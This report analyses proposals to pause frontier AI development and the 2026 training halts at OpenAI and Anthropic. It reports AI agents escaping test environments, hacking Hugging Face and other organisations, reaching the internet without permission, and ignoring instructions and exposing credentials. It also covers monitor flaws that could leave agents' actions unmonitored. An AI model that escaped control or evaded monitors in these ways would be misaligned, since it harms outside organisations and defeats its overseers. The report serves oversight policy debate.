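Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would reach the second figure in less than twelve days. That limit is so low by 2026 standards that a pause adopted now at this level would forbid companies to train even models much weaker than the ones their customers already use.

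PauseAI is clearer than most about who would decide when its pause ends. It proposes a treaty creating an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and the release of models. The agency could approve training above the GPT-4 level only if somebody could guarantee the system's safety, and PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over any such system. It accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end.

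A guarantee is a much higher standard than regulators demand of medicines or aircraft. The agency could probably lift the pause only by interpreting "guarantee" loosely, and people who had supported the treaty because it promised one would feel cheated. The pause might also have to cover more research the longer it lasted. PauseAI expects better chips and methods to make training much cheaper, so it suggests limiting the publication of efficient training methods and even the improvement of computer hardware.

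PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. Individual countries could pause earlier, but the group doesn't expect any of them to stay paused for long while others continue.

In September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts made a similarly broad demand for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their demand covers models that companies are building now, unlike the 2025 statement, which concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist.

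### A bill in Congress

That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

Only the second part is a conditional moratorium. As with the 2014 pause on virus research, the government could end the moratorium by making rules, whether or not the rules were any good. But the bill would have much more force than a funding pause, because it would bind private companies throughout the United States.

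The bill would also change who benefits from delay. Now, a company that dislikes regulation gains when Congress fails to act. Under the bill, that company would have to stay paused until the rules existed, so it would have a strong reason to want them soon, and probably to want them weak. People who never want the work to resume could keep it stopped by blocking the rules.

The bill is unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected even the slower pace Amodei proposed in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

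### Anthropic's unanswered questions

In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon reach full recursive self-improvement, designing and training their own successors without human help. It said development could then outpace people's ability to understand or redirect it.

Anthropic says a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and an adjudicator. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore points out that the company supplied none of them (*Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). He asks what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would have to understand a model's inner workings, and who would verify the new institutions. Without such criteria, he writes, a pause is "merely a deferral".

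How serious this omission is depends on what Anthropic was asking for. Hahn describes a call for a worldwide pause. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) describes a call for the option to pause, a more modest request. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to bring officials, scientists, campaigners and competitors together to work out how a pause might operate. A company that wants an option can reasonably leave some details to those talks. Even so, Anthropic had named the three hardest parts of the design and made no suggestion about any of them, although few organisations know more about the technology.

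The conditions for starting a pause were also demanding. Anthropic thought a halt by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, so it described a pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" in *Same Song, New Ticker*, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical about Anthropic's motive, but the conditions for ending a pause matter only if it can start.

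Anthropic filed confidentially to go public three days before the report and released new models five days after it. Hahn does not think the filing discredits the proposal, and it is little evidence either way about whether the danger is real. But it is a good reason not to let the companies decide when a pause ends.

A few days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar suggestion. The Decoder quotes their plan for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This would make a specific body responsible for coordinating a slowdown, but it leaves open how that body would determine when slowing was needed and when it no longer was.

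### The means to slow down

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that there were 1,178 signatories and that they asked the US government to support international work on tools that could slow frontier development if necessary.

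The employees were not asking for a pause, so it would be unfair to fault them for not saying what would end one. They wanted governments to be able to slow the work before anyone decided whether to slow it. That order is sensible because a government that cannot tell whether training has stopped will struggle to enforce any condition for restarting it.

The request was also easy to support, because a company could endorse it while believing that nobody would ever need to use the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said the main difficulty was finding a mechanism that would not let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, and that would not look like collusion between them.

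### A limit based on how well a model predicts

By September, Pachocki was hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". On 22 November he proposed setting these bars using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or computer code.

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and, at each step, gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. For example, if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its score would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

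The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities OpenAI saw appear in its models as their scores fell. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
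| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model solved long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, but OpenAI does not know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to not crossing it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models become better at noticing when people are testing them. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027.

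Among the AI proposals, Pachocki's is closest to the 1997 US hold on pig-tissue trials, which companies could end by developing a test for one virus. People can likewise build and test a monitoring tool, but in 1997 a regulator was already in place to judge the virus tests. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the first reports did not describe any other developer agreeing to the plan.

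Developers can watch perplexity fall during a training run, so they could stop at an agreed score without knowing which abilities would appear beyond it. This is a clear advantage over a limit defined by dangerous abilities, which they could test for only after building the model.

Mint's *Explained* sets out several problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies train and test on different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and a very small improvement near it could bring a large jump in ability. Most seriously, letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

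In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own figures, although the models were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, and a company that reached the limit could spend more on those later stages. Pachocki's proposal would therefore depend heavily on its "other measurements", about which he has said less.

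### A second limit, on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this plan in a statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the statement's two principles. The first is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The second is that there should be a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

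The thresholds and the limit on superintelligence would need different kinds of decision. Engineers could in principle settle whether a monitor catches bad behaviour often enough. But in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He wants the limit to rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grow. Like the scientists who asked for "broad societal consensus" on genome editing in 2015, he has not explained who would declare that society had decided. His proposal is a little easier to work with than theirs, because a limit that can rise in steps does not require people to agree on a permanent one.

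Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. Each company would judge for itself whether it was about to break that commitment, unless the shared standards give the decision to an outsider.

### A wait before each model helps to build the next

Amodei's September essay proposed "pacing the frontier" in three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and Altman made the same distinction in The Free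 Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

A slower pace has no obvious end point, so this plan does not require deciding when to resume, but deciding how slow is slow enough is equally hard. In September, Amodei answered mostly that safety work should have time to keep up and that the outside evaluators should confirm it. He wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time to pass (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

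Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was more specific. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he also outlined a law based on five principles, which Common Dreams summarises:

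1. Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

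The second and fifth principles could each stop work until a company met a safety standard, so Amodei's law would contain conditional halts even though he rejects a general pause. The length of these halts would depend on the thresholds and on who judged whether a company had met them.

The waiting period has the most complete design of any proposal from the companies. It would begin when a new frontier model arrives. The company could still use that model for purposes other than research, and could continue research with older models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the period would end on a fixed date unless a qualified agency extended it. Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

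If a new model needs t days to build its successor and must first wait w days, a chain of such models can pass through at most 365/(t + w) generations in a year. If t is 30 days, a 90-day wait cuts the number from about twelve to three. If AI became so good at research that t fell to 5 days, the wait would cut it from 73 to just under four. The rule would therefore have its greatest effect when models can build their successors quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears most.

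However, the plan would not limit how much each generation of AI improved on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection holds if a few very large improvements are as dangerous as many small ones.

Letting the wait expire by default is also questionable, because the company could go ahead even if the agency were short of staff or had not finished its assessment. Since Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous, it would be safer to require the agency's approval to end the wait.

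thezvi asks who would audit the companies' risk reports, and what power the auditors would have over a company that treated the exercise as a formality. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer would be useful, because Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause, the fear of falling behind authoritarian states, would then disappear, while the other two would remain. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

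### Objections to any limit

Some people reject all these limits. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has called Anthropic's approach regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. Fudan University reports that in June he accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position while continuing to advance its own technology, and of trying to suppress cheaper open-source models. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

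The argument about costs applies better to audits and risk reports, which a small company might struggle to pay for, than to the waiting period. A start-up without a frontier model would not have to wait, so the rule would slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than Amodei's essays are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals, says the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

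Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, disputes the danger itself. He argued in June that Anthropic's evidence mostly concerned programming tools that people supervise, which are very different from AI that improves itself. If he is right, there may be no need for a special limit on self-improvement. But the waiting period would then also do less harm than its critics fear, because a 90-day delay matters little for a new model that contributes little to AI research.

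Critics who want stricter rules also use the term "regulatory capture". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They therefore expect case-by-case regulation to let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Sacks, by contrast, fears that officials would refuse newcomers too often.

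Amodei's plans have had little support outside the industry. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November essay. China's state-run *Global Times* had already dismissed the September plan as an attempt to hold back the country's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### The proposals side by side

An empty cell means that the proposal leaves that part open.

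| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Lifting condition | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Immediate | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | |
| PauseAI, 2024 version | A treaty, or national action before it | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | |
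| Anthropic's report, June 2026 | | Frontier AI development | | |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | "If necessary" | Frontier AI development | | |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | The bill becomes law | Advanced AI development, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Comprehensive federal regulations; none for the ban | The federal government, which would make the rules |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | A model reaches an agreed limit, not yet set | Progress beyond the limit | A milestone in monitoring, not yet defined | |
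| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A company trains a new frontier model | Using that model to develop more capable ones | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A qualified agency, for extensions |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Progress beyond the threshold | Sufficient safeguards; at first, that people can monitor the models | |

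## How have AI companies decided when to resume?

AI companies have decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026, mostly for days or weeks. In each case the company set the terms for restarting and judged whether it had met them, and no outsider had the power to keep the work stopped.

### What the companies had promised

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* dates the first version to 19 September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the containment levels for biological laboratories, and each level required certain safeguards. If a model was about to need safeguards the company did not have, Anthropic promised to pause training until it had them.

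Anthropic's policy was, on paper, a fairly complete conditional moratorium. A test result would stop the work, which could resume only once a list of safeguards was in place. But Anthropic wrote the list, ran the tests and rewrote the policy several times. It first applied the policy's third level in 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and never announced a pause in training under the original promise.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

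The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival. However, the revised promise applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by stopping. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed, but one careless company could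 still lower the standard for another.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI promised to slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable, and gave its August pause as an example.

### The halts of 2026

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Stated condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after a May incident | A model disobeyed a researcher | That model | Unclear | Two weeks |
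| OpenAI, July | Its agents' attack on another company | Research jobs in which top models could run code or reach the internet | Each job meets new security controls | Varied; some jobs still stopped on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | The same attack, and signs that a new model was unusually good at hacking | One stage of training for models meant for release | Stronger defences and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
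| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned run of that kind | More evidence that the safeguards worked and the models behaved well | Start date unclear |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet without permission | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A verified repair and further security tests | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed breaches of three outside organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unclear | Several weeks |
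| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard | The start of training for its next model | The company's satisfaction with its safety progress | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Each new model that advances the frontier | Using that model to improve future ones | A date | 14 days |

### OpenAI's staged restart

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that the magazine could not name. OpenAI then learned that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability.

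OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) is the main account of what the company did. Immediately after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters. It soon let them run code again in a more limited way, then considered each research job separately. Some resumed under the new controls, others needed changes first, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold when the post appeared. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first.

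This resembles the gradual restarts that worked best in biotechnology. Astra and all hacking-related work faced stricter rules than less capable models did, so OpenAI didn't have to declare everything safe at once. It also continued the research that could help it understand the problem.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning only for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), and extended its monitoring to more of its work. It described the new security requirements in general terms but did not say what test it had used to decide that two weeks were enough.

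OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It first wanted to use smaller runs to learn how the models behaved, check whether the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. This condition addressed the underlying concern more directly than a fixed number of days, but it didn't specify how much evidence was enough, so OpenAI could have honestly claimed to have met it after one encouraging experiment or many. The company later gave 28 August as the restart date, ten days after the announcement.

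OpenAI estimated that its continuing monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said the security work had caused expensive delays to its research. These burdens make it less likely that the pause was only for show. They also leave competitors who skip the monitoring with more computing power for other work.

### The September halt

OpenAI had resumed its largest training run about three weeks before another model got past the company's controls and reached the public internet. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

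The sources disagree about when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, and NDTV probably left out the zero. Kahn wrote on 26 September that the escape had happened the previous weekend, and 20 September was a Sunday. OpenAI also said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

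The timeline in Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) shows which of the August repairs had worked. The monitoring system raised an alert 12 minutes after the breach, and a human reviewer confirmed it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this confirmed alert had that priority, the teams missed the target by about two hours.

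OpenAI's report on the incident referred to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. A safety case that relies on two independent barriers is supposed to hold if one fails, but only if detection leads quickly to action.

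The company stopped the affected run, then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. However, it decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The first half of the condition was narrow enough for engineers to determine whether it had been met. The second half required OpenAI to run tests but did not require any particular result. Similarly, the 1974 halt on fetal research required a commission to report, whatever it concluded.

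OpenAI tested its research environments by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, move between systems and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred frontier training from the internet, improved its ability to shut down runs, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models for this work, so it presumably had to exempt some tool use from the halt in order to end the halt.

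According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route, or an easy one that monitors would notice but people might not block in time, as happened in September.

The 11 days are counted from the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped one run. Its decision to stop everything else came later, by 25 September at the latest, so most of the work was paused for between 6 and 11 days.

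### Learning about a restart afterwards

OpenAI did not disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October. It had also announced the two-week summer pause only after it ended. The May case took longest to emerge. Infobae reports that a model one researcher was using had twice ignored instructions and exposed the researcher's access credentials. OpenAI withdrew the model for two weeks but did not disclose the episode until September.

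IT Brief New Zealand describes the return of a paused internal model, possibly the same one. OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved, and said the new controls caught far more of its actions. This is a fair test of whether a company has fixed the failures it already knows about, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to delay disclosure. Describing a weakness before repairing it may help attackers, and the tests OpenAI ran during the September halt uncovered a flaw in widely used software whose maintainers needed time to respond. But OpenAI could have announced the date of its restart without describing any flaws. The influenza researchers who ended their pause in 2013 did so in a public letter, so critics could object immediately. OpenAI's models had been training for 22 days before anyone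 could object to the October restart.

### What METR and Redwood checked

Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI from the inside in 2026, but neither was reviewing a decision to resume. METR measures what AI systems can do and investigates their risks, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control.

The first investigation concerned the attack itself. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints METR's account of the work that two of its staff and a Redwood researcher did at OpenAI over a total of six days. They mostly studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed no information that mattered to their conclusions.

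The second was a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and supplied their computers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored.

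By the time METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October, OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Neither they nor anyone else outside the company had verified this. OpenAI's assurance may well be true, but it does not cover any weaknesses in other systems.

The timing also limits the review. The evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings could not establish whether the expanded system was good enough for the August restart. The evaluators had also left more than a month before the September breach.

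The public also learned less from the second exercise than from the first. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary that the company could edit to remove sensitive information. This time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected more openness in future. AI companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and a detailed list of weaknesses would be dangerous to publish. But a short public statement that someone had retested the repairs would not have revealed secrets or described weaknesses in detail.

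The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company resumed training while it was still reviewing past activity, so it did not yet know the full extent of the problem, though finishing the review first might have taken months.

### Anthropic's summer halts

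Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Halting the evaluations was sensible, because they had themselves become a source of harm. But a company also uses evaluations to learn how dangerous its models are. The longer the evaluations are halted, the less the company knows about any models it continues to develop. A government that wanted to copy this kind of halt would also have to limit training or set a date by which safer evaluations had to begin.

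### Moving the next model to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular security incident or concern prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

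Most of the pauses in biotechnology and medicine began after an alarming experiment or a political dispute, and OpenAI's summer halts followed an attack. A precautionary delay is an improvement because the company acts before an incident happens.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports the work that Anthropic listed for the extra weeks. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It was also improving its training data and tasks, and checking important new methods for safety before adopting them.

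Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress, which leaves the decision to the company's own judgment. The announcement names several activities that outsiders can ask about, but no level of security or alignment that Anthropic must reach. If pretraining starts on time, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it met a demanding standard or lowered the standard to fit the date.

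It is also hard to confirm that there was a delay, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. There are two partial checks. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could presumably look at its schedule. Anthropic also became a listed company on 19 November, and lying to investors about its next product would be legally risky. Neither check would show whether the January decision was a good one.

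### How much is six weeks?

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if Anthropic gave up six full weeks of progress, it sacrificed between about 12% and 23% of an American lead over China that it considers important.

The announcement came shortly after METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that rate, six weeks of work achieves about as much as twelve weeks did before. This supports Amodei's claim about what the company gives up by waiting, but it also suggests that a single delay changes little, because it sets one model back by six weeks and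 the company can then continue at twice its former speed.

The delay in capability may also be shorter than six weeks. Anthropic postponed pretraining but not all its research, so a model that starts in January could benefit from methods that were not ready in November. Moving a hundred people to safety work would offset some of this benefit.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, especially less than two weeks after an initial public offering, so the rise does not show that the delay cost the company little. It does count against the claim that investors will always punish a company for waiting.

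### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and he called the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thinks a 14-day wait is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape Anthropic's control, and that no progress takes place during the waits. Six waits would then delay the escape by only 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Amodei.

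Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions, so Häggström's calculation is also a good argument for the longer waits. If models needed only 5 days to build a successor, as in the earlier example, a 14-day wait would still allow a new generation every 19 days, leaving people little time to study one model before the next arrived.

Amodei's best defence is that a small wait might teach something or persuade others. Anthropic will have to decide which research counts as improving future models, and it may discover how easily staff can get round the rule. He also believes companies copy one another's responsible practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. Unless a rival adopts a wait of its own, the experiment will have little effect beyond the 84 days of waiting. Anthropic has not said how long it would run the experiment before lengthening or abandoning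 it.

Häggström reads Amodei as unwilling to adopt the longer waits without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He rejects that condition, arguing that anyone who might be about to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that several prominent writers on AI debated that autumn. Amodei would presumably reject the premise, because he thinks that people can build AI safely. The two therefore disagree mainly about the danger, and choosing between waits of 14, 60 or 90 days would not settle that disagreement.

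### Repairing defences and waiting for oversight

Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic halts were meant to repair or improve one company's defences. They were much shorter than most halts in biology and medicine because engineers could fix a weakness, test the result and go back to work. The 1997 American hold on pig-tissue trials was similarly narrow, but the Food and Drug Administration decided when each company had done enough to resume.

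A pause conditional on outside oversight is meant to last until someone other than the company can review the work and stop it if necessary. OpenAI, by contrast, could repair its networks and resume without such a reviewer. Its September halt ended in less than two weeks partly because the company did not have to wait for anyone else, so the quick restart is no evidence that a government could build a regulator quickly.

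These halts also have little in common with the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume only after putting precautions in place and reaching certain safety thresholds. Astra's possible Critical rating in August was the kind of finding that could have triggered a coordinated pause, but OpenAI said it would act alone while the industry worked out shared standards.

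A pause for repairs can still include an outside check. OpenAI could have asked METR and Redwood to return for a few days in late September and retest the repaired systems before training resumed. Both already knew the company's monitoring, and a few extra days would have added little to the delays OpenAI had already accepted. Anthropic has more time to arrange something similar. Before January, it could write down the standard its safeguards must meet, let its embedded evaluators judge whether they meet it, and publish the evaluators' judgment before pretraining begins.

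## Could a pause on training large AI systems hold?

A pause on training large AI systems could probably hold for two or three years if the United States and China both wanted it, because the largest training runs need too many specialised chips to hide easily. Enforcement would get harder every year, since developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer chips. For now, the bigger obstacle is that neither government wants a pause.

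### How AI training differs from biology

Six features largely decide how much of the work a pause can reach.

| Feature | Biology and medicine | Training frontier models | Effect on an AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | From about 20 projects in 2014 to laboratories in many countries in 1974 | A small group of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
| Public funds | Most American pauses withheld federal money | Investors and customers pay | Harder |
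| Commercial stakes | Usually small when the pause began | Among the largest in the economy | Harder |
| Rivalry between states | Rarely important, apart from secret weapons work | Each side fears falling behind | Harder |
| Visibility | An experiment fits in an ordinary laboratory | A run occupies a huge data centre for months | Easier |
| Copying | Trained scientists can repeat published methods | Anyone who holds a finished model can copy the file | Harder once a dangerous model exists |

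A government that does not control the funding would have to order companies to stop, and it may be able to do so quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Access returned in stages and was worldwide again on 1 July, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). That order applied to models already in use, and an order to stop training might need different legal powers.

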